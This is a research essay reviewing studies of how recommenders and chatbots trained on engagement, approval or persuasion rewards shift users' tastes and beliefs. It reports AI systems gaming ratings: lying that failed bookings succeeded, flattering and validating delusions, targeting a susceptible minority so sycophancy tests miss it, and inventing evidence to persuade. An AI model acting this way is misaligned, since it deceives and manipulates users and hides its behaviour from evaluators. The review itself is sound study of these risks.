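Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared short and long horizons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone at about 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. Users also tended to adapt their tastes to what they expected to see. The table gives the value of the items that users chose over a session, measured by three sets of tastes.

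| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced 31% more engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original standards. The short-horizon system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Shortening a recommender's horizon therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

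In the last column, training also rewarded the system for choices that suited users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but in their results engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the short-horizon system, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. Ashton and Franklin object to using random recommendations as the standard for how tastes change naturally. They also point out that people welcome some changes, and give the example that one of them would like to enjoy mushrooms.

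Carroll and colleagues also proposed a way to check a new ranker before releasing it. They trained a model on logs of past choices to predict how tastes would evolve under a different ranker. In the simulation, the model put the penalized and unpenalized systems in the right order but overestimated the unpenalized ones, scoring one at 7.17 on the sum of the three measures when the true figure was 3.36. The method depends on an assumption about how people's choices follow from their tastes, and on real users nobody could check the inferred tastes against the truth.

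This shows that a system can learn to shift users when it is able to and doing so increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift users, and that not every real setting will be like that. They also noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate users' preferences in practice.

### How deployed recommenders are trained

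Cai and colleagues describe the standard recommender of 2023 as predicting the immediate response to a single item or a list of items. Some companies already used reinforcement learning, but not necessarily for long-run planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes live tests at YouTube that Chen and colleagues published in 2019. The most successful change raised viewing time by 0.85%. It corrected for the influence of an earlier recommender's choices on the training logs, so the gain is little evidence about the effects of planning further ahead. A commenter on the forum post found a paper on Facebook's use of reinforcement learning to make decisions about notifications, and considered it a reason for more concern. The same commenter acknowledged that a short-sighted method might have worked equally well.

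Kuaishou's system is much closer to what Russell had in mind. Its training minimizes the time until users next open the app, summed over future sessions with a discount factor of 0.95. In the break-even example, that is high enough to favour the shifting feed if the change lasts at least eight sessions. But the system can change users only crudely. At each request it sets the eight weights in a scoring formula like X's, which then picks six videos. It can favour videos that draw comments, which might be the angrier ones, but it can't choose a political viewpoint directly.

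Newer systems differ in the time spans they optimize over. *RecoMind* (2025) describes one that plans within a single session on a video streaming platform. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Makeev and colleagues, 2026) applies session-level training to the stage that selects candidates. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a Pinterest test of a model trained to predict whether people will return to posts they saved. The test ran for two months with around 12 million users per group. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a second Kuaishou system, which optimizes the long-run value of each pairing of a user and a creator.

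| System | What training counts | Change in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| RecoMind | Activity later in the same session | Videos watched +8.85% |
| Pinterest, 2025 | Return to saved posts within one and seven days | Clicks on revisited posts +0.95% to +1.42% |
| Kuaishou, 2023 | Time until the next visit, over many sessions | App openings +0.450%, next-day retention +0.053% |
| Kuaishou, 2025 | Long-run value of user and creator pairs | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |

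The companies consider even the smallest of these gains worthwhile, but gains this small suggest that few users changed a lot. The lasting shift in the break-even example raises clicks by 40%. If Kuaishou's 2023 system raised app openings by the same percentage in the users it changed, about one user in ninety could account for its whole gain of 0.45%. Many more users could have changed slightly. The comparison group's ranker might also have been changing users, and if so, the difference between the groups would understate the effect of both rankers.

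The timing of the gains isn't decisive either. A system that invests in changing its users should do worse at first and better later. Kuaishou's app openings rose steadily from the start of the test for about 100 days, with a sharp increase after day 80. The early rise doesn't seem to fit that pattern. The late increase could mean that users were changing, but it could equally mean that the system was still learning.

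A longer horizon can also improve engagement without any strategy for changing people. Before the live test, Cai and colleagues trained a basic version of their system in a simulator built from real logs. Counting future sessions (γ = 0.9) instead of only the current one raised next-day retention from 59.6% to 60.1%. The simulator predicted reactions, departures and returns, and a system could improve these just by learning when to stop pushing long videos on tired people.

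Pinterest's latest approach avoids most long-run planning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that return visits are rare, arrive late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation. Reinforcement learning, they add, needs a lot of data and has to choose among an enormous number of items. They looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later use, and trained the ranker on that. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth predicted more later use, while clicking on a little of everything predicted less after they adjusted for how many posts the user had seen. The system now runs on Pinterest's home feed, search, related posts and notifications.

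Because the reward arrives within the session, a ten-session plan is harder to learn in training. Yet Pinterest chose its proxies by looking for a change in users. Wang and colleagues examined what people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks did just before becoming active on at least three days a week. About 4% made that transition. Pinterest therefore rewards its ranker for user behaviour that tends to come before a new habit. The analysis was observational, so much of the pattern may come from people who were about to use Pinterest more anyway, for example because they were planning a wedding.

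The published results for these systems measure only how much people use them. They don't include surveys of what users liked or believed before and after, or Kasirzadeh and Evans's test of what the ranker would have recommended if it couldn't affect anyone. Deployed systems now have horizons long enough for Russell's argument to apply, but there is no good public evidence that any of them has learned to shift its users' tastes to increase later engagement.

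### From tastes to beliefs

Russell's argument is about preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but their simulation changes the user's chance of clicking. A left-wing user whose chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises from 40% to 75% may have become more convinced of left-wing claims, or may just have developed a taste for political argument. Krueger and colleagues model only their simulated users' interests, though they justify the growth of those interests partly with a finding about beliefs, that people who have seen a fake news story judge it more accurate.

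Long-run engagement would reward changing a user's belief if the new belief makes them use the service more, for long enough to make up for any engagement lost while persuading them. For example, someone who comes to believe that a lost civilization built the pyramids would plausibly watch many more hours of video on the subject. Other beliefs can reduce use, as when a good explanation of vaccine safety convinces a worried parent, who then stops looking for videos about it. An engagement objective with a long horizon would favour the first change over the second, regardless of which belief is true.

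Training a feed on long-run engagement would favour the easiest way to get extra clicks, which will often be to change users' tastes rather than their beliefs. A feed can keep an undecided viewer watching videos about a new tram line just by making the dispute entertaining. Convincing him that the tram is a mistake might also keep him watching, or it might settle the matter and let him move on to something else.

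*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), simulates users whose positions on a political spectrum move in response to what they see. Sparr trained separate systems with rewards designed to polarize or depolarize these users, so the designer, not engagement, determined the direction of the change. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current systems could do it.

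The field experiment on X measured real political views but didn't compare rankers with different horizons. A better test would train two rankers on the same signals and vary only the horizon. If Russell's argument extends to beliefs, people assigned to the longer-horizon ranker should end up with views that differ more from a control group's, in ways that keep them returning to the platform.

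## What language models learn from engagement and approval

A chatbot writes its own text, so if engagement or approval rewards changing what people believe, its training can try far more ways of doing so than a feed's training can. Most researchers who have trained language models on these signals used simulated users. The evidence on real people comes from companies' live tests, logs of ratings, and experiments on how flattering chatbots affect their users.

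### Chai's reward models

Chai's app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. The chatbot was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is small by today's standards. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data made it dull. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and a reward model chose the one the user saw.

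The labels came from the chat logs, so nobody had to rate the replies. Under the continuation label, a reply counts as good (1) if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages, and as bad (0) otherwise. With a threshold of two, a conversation with six chatbot replies gives four ones followed by two zeros. Under the retry label, a reply gets a 1 unless the user pressed a button to request a different one. A third label gives a 1 only to replies that get a 1 under both of the others.

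Chai tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Messages per conversation | Requests for a different reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
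| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users came back on day 30 to the chatbot without a reward model, the best version would have brought back about 13%.

Of the three reward models, the continuation model lengthened conversations most but raised retention least, by 12.1%. The retry model raised retention by 24.7% while barely lengthening conversations. Irvine and colleagues give margins of about 4.5 points on the retention figures. If those are standard errors, the gap between these two models is about two standard errors and is probably real, while the gap between 24.7% and the third model's 30.3% could easily be chance. It is hard to say why the retry model did so well, since the continuation model cut requests for a different reply by slightly more. Some replies may get an answer without leaving people glad they stayed. For example, some companion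 apps respond to a goodbye by guilt-tripping the user, and the continuation label gives such a response the highest score as long as the user keeps writing back.

Chai also tried training on user approval. It asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings are four stars, so the lower ratings are more informative. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points), but one trained to predict ratings of at least three stars raised it by 9.8%.

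The company was testing its own product, and the paper leaves some of its numbers blank. But the effects are large, and the retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 people. The tests show that even a crude reward model can keep people using a chatbot. Nobody asked the users what they believed, so the tests can't show whether the chatbot also persuaded them. The set-up gave persuasion little chance to develop, because in Chai's later tests the reward model received only the last 256 tokens of a conversation, roughly 200 words, and predicted the user's next couple of messages. A persuasive reply would have scored well only if it made people write back almost at once.

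### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

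In most of the settings, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well at the start. Within a few rounds it had learned something different in each.

| The simulated user | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to gamble, steal or drink | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |
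| Wants to book something, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Is unsure whether to try something risky | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |

In the first two settings, the quickest way to a high rating was to endorse what the user already wanted or thought, so the chatbot gained nothing by changing anyone's mind. In the last setting, it learned to persuade. A typical user in that setting wonders whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot gave its advice, another language model estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the simulation drew the outcome at random with that probability. Users who went ahead had a good time, which tended to raise their next rating.

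This rewards persuasion. Suppose, for example, that a user who tries bingo rates the second reply 9, and a user who doesn't rates it 6.

| | Honest advice | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 7 | 6.5 |
| Chance that the user tries bingo | 20% | 70% |
| Expected second rating | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Average rating | 6.8 | 7.3 |

Encouragement scores higher than honest advice when training counts both ratings, although honest advice would score higher on the first rating alone. This is Russell's argument on a very small scale, with a horizon of two replies instead of weeks of browsing, and here training did produce the strategy.

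In the booking setting, the chatbot used persuasion as a fallback for lying. The researchers tried to stop the lying by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it more often cast doubt on the plan, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users who still wanted to book were unlikely to give a good rating, so once the filter had blocked the lie, changing their minds was the next easiest option.

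Williams and colleagues also varied how many users rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to pick them out from notes about their personality and behaved properly with everyone else. It could also do this when the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two kinds of user, it used the conversation to tell them apart, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

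A chatbot that targets only a few susceptible users would be hard to detect in a belief survey. If it moved 2% of its users by 20 points and left the rest alone, the average would shift by 0.4 points. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, didn't detect the targeting either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original.

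These results show what behavior training can produce when ratings reward it. Experiments with simulated users can't show how often real ratings do. The researchers made the booking tool fail every time and made risky choices turn out well, and they acknowledge that both are unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of real users needs to behave this way. That is fair, but the minority must still exist and press the rating buttons.

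The study also does not show durable belief change. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming", because the chatbot exploited flaws in the ratings, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in users. They also tried training over horizons of up to ten replies, but training became unstable and the chatbot's behaviour got no noticeably worse, so the study gives little evidence about gradual attempts to change someone.

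### Posts that win over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) report that training language models for engagement on social media increased engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

In one study, a language model wrote two posts about the same news article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different biographies, each of whom chose the post they preferred, and training made the majority's choice more likely. The headline figures come from a version in which the model also learned to predict the readers' comments on the two posts. "Engagement" here means how often the trained model's post beat one by the untrained model. For Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, the figure was 57.5%, where two equally good models would each win 50%. This is closer to an approval signal than to an engagement metric, because it doesn't measure clicks, replies or return visits.

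"Disinformation" is the share of posts that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as departing from the article. It rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. One flagged post changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. That is false, but it would give few readers a very different idea of what had happened.

By contrast, the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, had less disinformation in its winning posts after training (5.53%, down from 7.78%), and it still beat its untrained version 52.4% of the time. Making up details is therefore only one way to please this audience, and two models are too few to show whether it is the more common one.

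Both models became less accurate and more populist when they wrote campaign statements for simulated voters. The abstract reports a 4.9% gain in "vote share" alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The voters chose between two statements for the same candidate, so the gain doesn't show that any simulated voter would have switched candidates.

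Only the sales task included a test on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so some of what it learned from simulated customers carried over to real ones. El and Zou did not test whether readers of the social media posts believed the false details. If some did, the belief change would be a by-product, as it seems to be with feeds.

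### How real users rate being agreed with

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model had become strikingly sycophantic. In a post-mortem on 2 May, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI said the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions.

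Users in small A/B tests had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. User approval therefore counted in the agreeable model's favour both in training and in the decision to release it. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the change in behaviour came from the ratings alone. OpenAI published no figures on whether anyone's beliefs had shifted.

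In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways they would regret. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,100 conversations.

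In these conversations and the milder ones like them, Claude confirmed what the user already suspected far more often than it made things up, which was rare. In one group of severe cases, people described ordinary events, such as technical glitches at work, as proof that someone was persecuting them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and they returned with a bigger conspiracy. Most of the distorting conversations escalated this way, with the user asking for validation and building on it.

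The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also better than average when the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. They were much worse when the user seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, for instance by sending an ex-partner a message it had written.

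This pattern would be expected if people rate a conversation by how it seems to them at the time. They may give a low rating over a mistake they recognise, but they have no reason to do so over a false belief they still hold. However, part of the pattern comes from the method, because the signs of an adopted belief included remarks that already express approval, such as "you've opened my eyes", and the signs of a bad action included regret. The comparison of conversations at risk is less circular, but it has no control group. People who enjoy agreement may both steer a chatbot towards it and rate generously, and it is impossible to tell from the logs what they would have thought of a more sceptical reply.

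Even so, these are real ratings, and they make the simulations by Williams and colleagues more plausible because some users give a thumbs-up to conversations that leave them worse informed.

### What flattery does to beliefs

If training on approval makes chatbots agree with users, that agreement may in turn change the users. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, reported in the September 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Some participants discussed a topic with a chatbot told to validate them, and others with one told to disagree. People who talked to the validating chatbot came away with more extreme political attitudes and more certainty about them. They also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

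According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, people enjoyed talking to the disagreeable chatbots less and were less willing to use them again, but nobody's views became less extreme. A company that chose between these chatbots by users' enjoyment or willingness to return would pick the one that reinforced their beliefs.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. Then, in three experiments with 2,405 participants, they compared flattering and non-flattering advice about interpersonal conflicts. The 2025 preprint gives results from one of these comparisons in points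 on the participants' rating scales.

| | Effect of flattery | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.08 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.51 | 0.13 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.38 | 0.09 |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring belief and future use in the same people. Flattery raised both but reduced an intention that matters to someone else. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* relays the researchers' explanation that flattering replies are less likely to mention the other person or their perspective.

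The study measured the effect on belief by comparing two chatbots, so flattery may have made people surer they were right, the more balanced replies may have made them less sure, or both. Participants also said only that they intended to return, and the result comes from a single interaction. Neither this study nor the political one shows that the beliefs lasted for weeks.

Later research mostly confirms that people like flattering chatbots, but suggests they may like them for reasons other than agreement. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it had understood them best or was the easiest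 to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates perceived flattery into three parts and correlates each with people's intention to use the chatbot. The correlation was near zero for uncritical agreement (0.01), positive for excitement (0.29), and negative for obsequiousness, or grovelling (−0.18). These are correlations across people, not across chatbots, but they are consistent with the idea that users come back for warmth and enthusiasm, and that agreement accompanies those traits.

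When people are trying to solve a technical problem, a chatbot's sycophancy may not affect how they rate it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked with a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most of them couldn't tell the two apart, and they rated both as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Training on ratings like these would not push a chatbot to become more or less sycophantic.

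### Why agreement pays better than persuasion

Suppose a user is 30% sure that a new tram line will cut traffic. A chatbot trained on approval can agree with her doubts and probably get a thumbs-up. Arguing for the tram may annoy her, and it increases the chatbot's reward only if persuading her leads to better ratings later in the same conversation. For most topics it won't, because agreeing with her from the start would have pleased her just as much. Training on either ratings or replies will therefore tend to teach a chatbot to find out what people think and side with them. In the simulations, persuasion appeared where agreeing with users' existing views was rewarded less, which happened when the booking tool had failed and when trying something risky raised the next rating.

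A chatbot that agrees with people shifts their beliefs in different directions. A flattering chatbot would make tram supporters surer of the tram and opponents surer of their doubts, and the two shifts can cancel out in an average. This reinforcement fits neither of the original claims about engagement well. The chatbot does more than hold people's attention, because it changes their beliefs, but nobody could use it to move a population towards a chosen view.

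Training could even separate approval from the reinforcement of users' views. Rathje and colleagues found that the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme, while enjoyment came from validation, which PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* also reports. If that holds up, training on approval rewards a chatbot for telling the user that her worry makes sense. It rewards leaving out the evidence for the tram only to the extent that users notice that evidence and mind it. A developer might keep most of the approval and avoid most of the reinforcement by training for sympathetic replies that present both sides. This is a hypothesis, because the preprint had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost wrote about it, and its chatbots followed instructions instead of learning from ratings.

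Developers also rarely train on raw thumbs-up alone. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit harmful agreement or replies that make people's decisions for them, and generated 32 replies to each with a Claude model. They then selected replies with one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stricter selection barely changed how common the bad replies were. So a broader reward model can offset most of the bias toward such replies in users' ratings, but it doesn't necessarily make them rarer.

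The evidence that these signals teach models to capture attention is strong, because Chai's tests measured this effect in real users. The evidence that they teach models to reinforce existing beliefs is fairly good, but it combines several separate findings: people tend to approve of responses that agree with them, agreement makes them surer of themselves, and they say they would come back for it. No published experiment has trained a chatbot on real users' ratings, randomly assigned people to it, and measured their beliefs a month later. The only evidence that approval teaches models to persuade people of new beliefs comes from simulations designed to reward persuasion. There is no such evidence, even from simulations, for engagement metrics such as replies and retention.

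Persuading someone usually means disagreeing with them first. In the conversations that lowered belief in conspiracy theories, the chatbot argued with people who had signed up for a study, but ordinary users can close the app. If they react like the participants in Rathje and colleagues' study, a chatbot that argues will get worse ratings and fewer return visits, and training on either signal will remove the disagreement before it can change many minds.

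## What language models learn when belief change is the reward

Developers can also reward a chatbot directly for changing people's opinions, so that it is rewarded for disagreeing with users whenever doing so changes their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this in three experiments on 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, though some people may have been counted more than once. Science published the research in December 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The preprint gives the detailed results.

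### Choosing the reply that changes opinions most

The researchers paid British adults a fixed fee to talk to a chatbot about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for one side using one of eight approaches, such as telling stories or citing evidence. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

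To build the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict from the conversation so far how much the person's opinion would change. In later experiments, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted opinion change. Chai had used the same procedure with four drafts, but its reward model predicted whether the user would keep chatting. Hackenburg's team also tried a simpler method on the open models, training them to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues.

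| Models | Method | Persuasion added, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two open Llama models | Reward model | +2.32 |
| Two open Llama models | Copying persuasive dialogues | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Commercial models, second experiment | Reward model | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Commercial models, third experiment | Reward model | +0.80 |

The persuasive effect of the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained 0.63 points across the two experiments combined. The two experiments' separate results differ by about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their drafts resemble one another, which is plausible because choosing the best of 12 nearly identical replies can't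 make much difference.

Copying may have failed because a dialogue can score well for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot wrote. If a participant had only a vague opinion, almost any argument might have moved them, and a model that copies the dialogue learns nothing useful. A reward model is also trained on the conversations that failed, so it can learn which replies tend to do better with similar people.

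Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and measured their opinions just before and after each text. A small Llama model trained on conspiracy websites wrote some of the texts. Additional training to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to favour whichever of two arguments had changed opinions more added only 0.03.

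The studies' different starting models may partly explain their different results. A model just trained on conspiracy websites is probably bad at ordinary argument, so imitation could improve it a lot, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a normal conversation. The result for pairs of arguments is also imprecise. With about 175 people per group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24. Both stages of training also used the same collection of arguments. Oddly, texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones, although a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points in the British research. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study and measured only immediate effects.

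### How much of the persuasion came from the reward

Most of the effect in the British experiments came from instructing the model to persuade people, rather than from rewarding persuasion. The small Llama model moved people by 6 points with the instruction alone, and the reward model added another 3.

Ordinary commercial training made a bigger difference than the reward model did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two are the same size. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training methods to show whether user feedback contributed. Both versions were instructed to persuade, so the newer one may simply have followed instructions better, and the comparison doesn't show that it would try to change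 anyone's mind unprompted.

### More claims, slightly less accurate

The reward model also led the open models to make 1.15 more checkable factual claims per conversation on average, and it lowered the share of claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. A language model rated the claims' accuracy, and on a sample of messages its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

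Hackenburg and colleagues argue that these claims are a large part of what persuades people. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots told to use deep canvassing, the listening approach that had worked on doorsteps in Miami, were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction. Across the eight approaches, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

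At that rate, however, the 1.15 extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that the reward model added, or 15%. The rate comes from comparing sets of instructions and may not apply to a choice between drafts, but it would have to be almost seven times as high to explain the whole gain. The reward model may also have favoured drafts with a better tone or claims more relevant to the person, which a count of claims doesn't measure.

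The loss of accuracy looks like a side effect. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all the experimental conditions, inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training the models to copy persuasive dialogues made them 4.89 points more accurate without making them measurably more persuasive.

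Inaccurate claims were more common in the most persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations whose combination of chatbot, instructions and training was predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. Training that rewards only opinion change does not favor accurate arguments over inaccurate ones that are equally persuasive.

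### What remained after a month

The reward model was trained on opinions that people reported immediately after talking to the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the first experiment again a month later. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and answered both surveys, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The effect of the conspiracy conversations lasted much better and had not measurably shrunk after two months. One possible reason is that the conspiracy believers chose the topic and gave their own reasons, so the chatbot could answer the arguments they would later go back to.

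None of the chatbots in the first experiment used the reward model, so the follow-up shows that a chatbot instructed to persuade can have a lasting effect, but not that the extra persuasion from training lasts. If those 2.32 points faded at the same rate as the rest, between 0.8 and 1.0 points would be left after a month.

The extra points could also fade faster. Suppose one reply moves opinion by 10 points, of which 2 remain after a month, while another moves it by 8 points, of which 4 remain. A reward model trained on immediate change would choose the first reply, which has half the lasting effect. If all effects faded by the same proportion, the reply with the largest immediate effect would also have the largest lasting effect, but nobody has tested whether this holds for the replies the reward model selected.

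Training on opinions measured a month later would avoid the problem but require many more conversations. If the differences between replies shrank to 40% of their original size while people's answers stayed as noisy as before, equally precise training would take about six times as many, or roughly 350,000, before allowing for participants who ignore the second survey.

### When the listener is a language model

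Some researchers avoid paying participants by using a second language model as the listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to argue for claims from human debates. A larger Llama model gave its position on a seven-point scale, and the reward was how far that position moved towards the claim. They then tested the trained model on listeners that were not used in training. The table shows the average movement over three rounds of argument for one of the two training methods they tested.

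| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The model persuaded all three listeners more after training, so it had learned more than the quirks of the one it trained against. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before training, the model shifted Mistral's beliefs six times as far as Llama's, so these results can't be used to predict how far it would shift a person's. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the listener had reacted reasonably, but they didn't have the model try to persuade them.

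*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined how this kind of training changes a model's tactics. The models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, played prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a prosecutor had made something up. After each of three rounds, a larger Qwen model playing the juror stated the probability that it would convict. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

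Training worked very well by this measure. With a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger one, out of a possible 90.

The prosecutors also became much less honest. Against the stubborn juror, they invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. They misrepresented real evidence more often and pressured the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Training against a juror who was harder to convince produced more of this behaviour. The smaller prosecutor used false information in nearly every case after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. The trained models also invented more when they played house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not trained for.

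Some of these inventions were not lies, because the model could not recognize them as false. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training made more mistakes. So training seems to have made the models worse at keeping track of the evidence as well as more prone to go beyond it.

Logical argument, false claims and pressure were all associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward was the same whichever tactic produced the shift, so training could favor whichever was easiest. Penalizing the dishonest tactics while giving the models guidance on acceptable ones produced the best compromise between honesty and persuasion.

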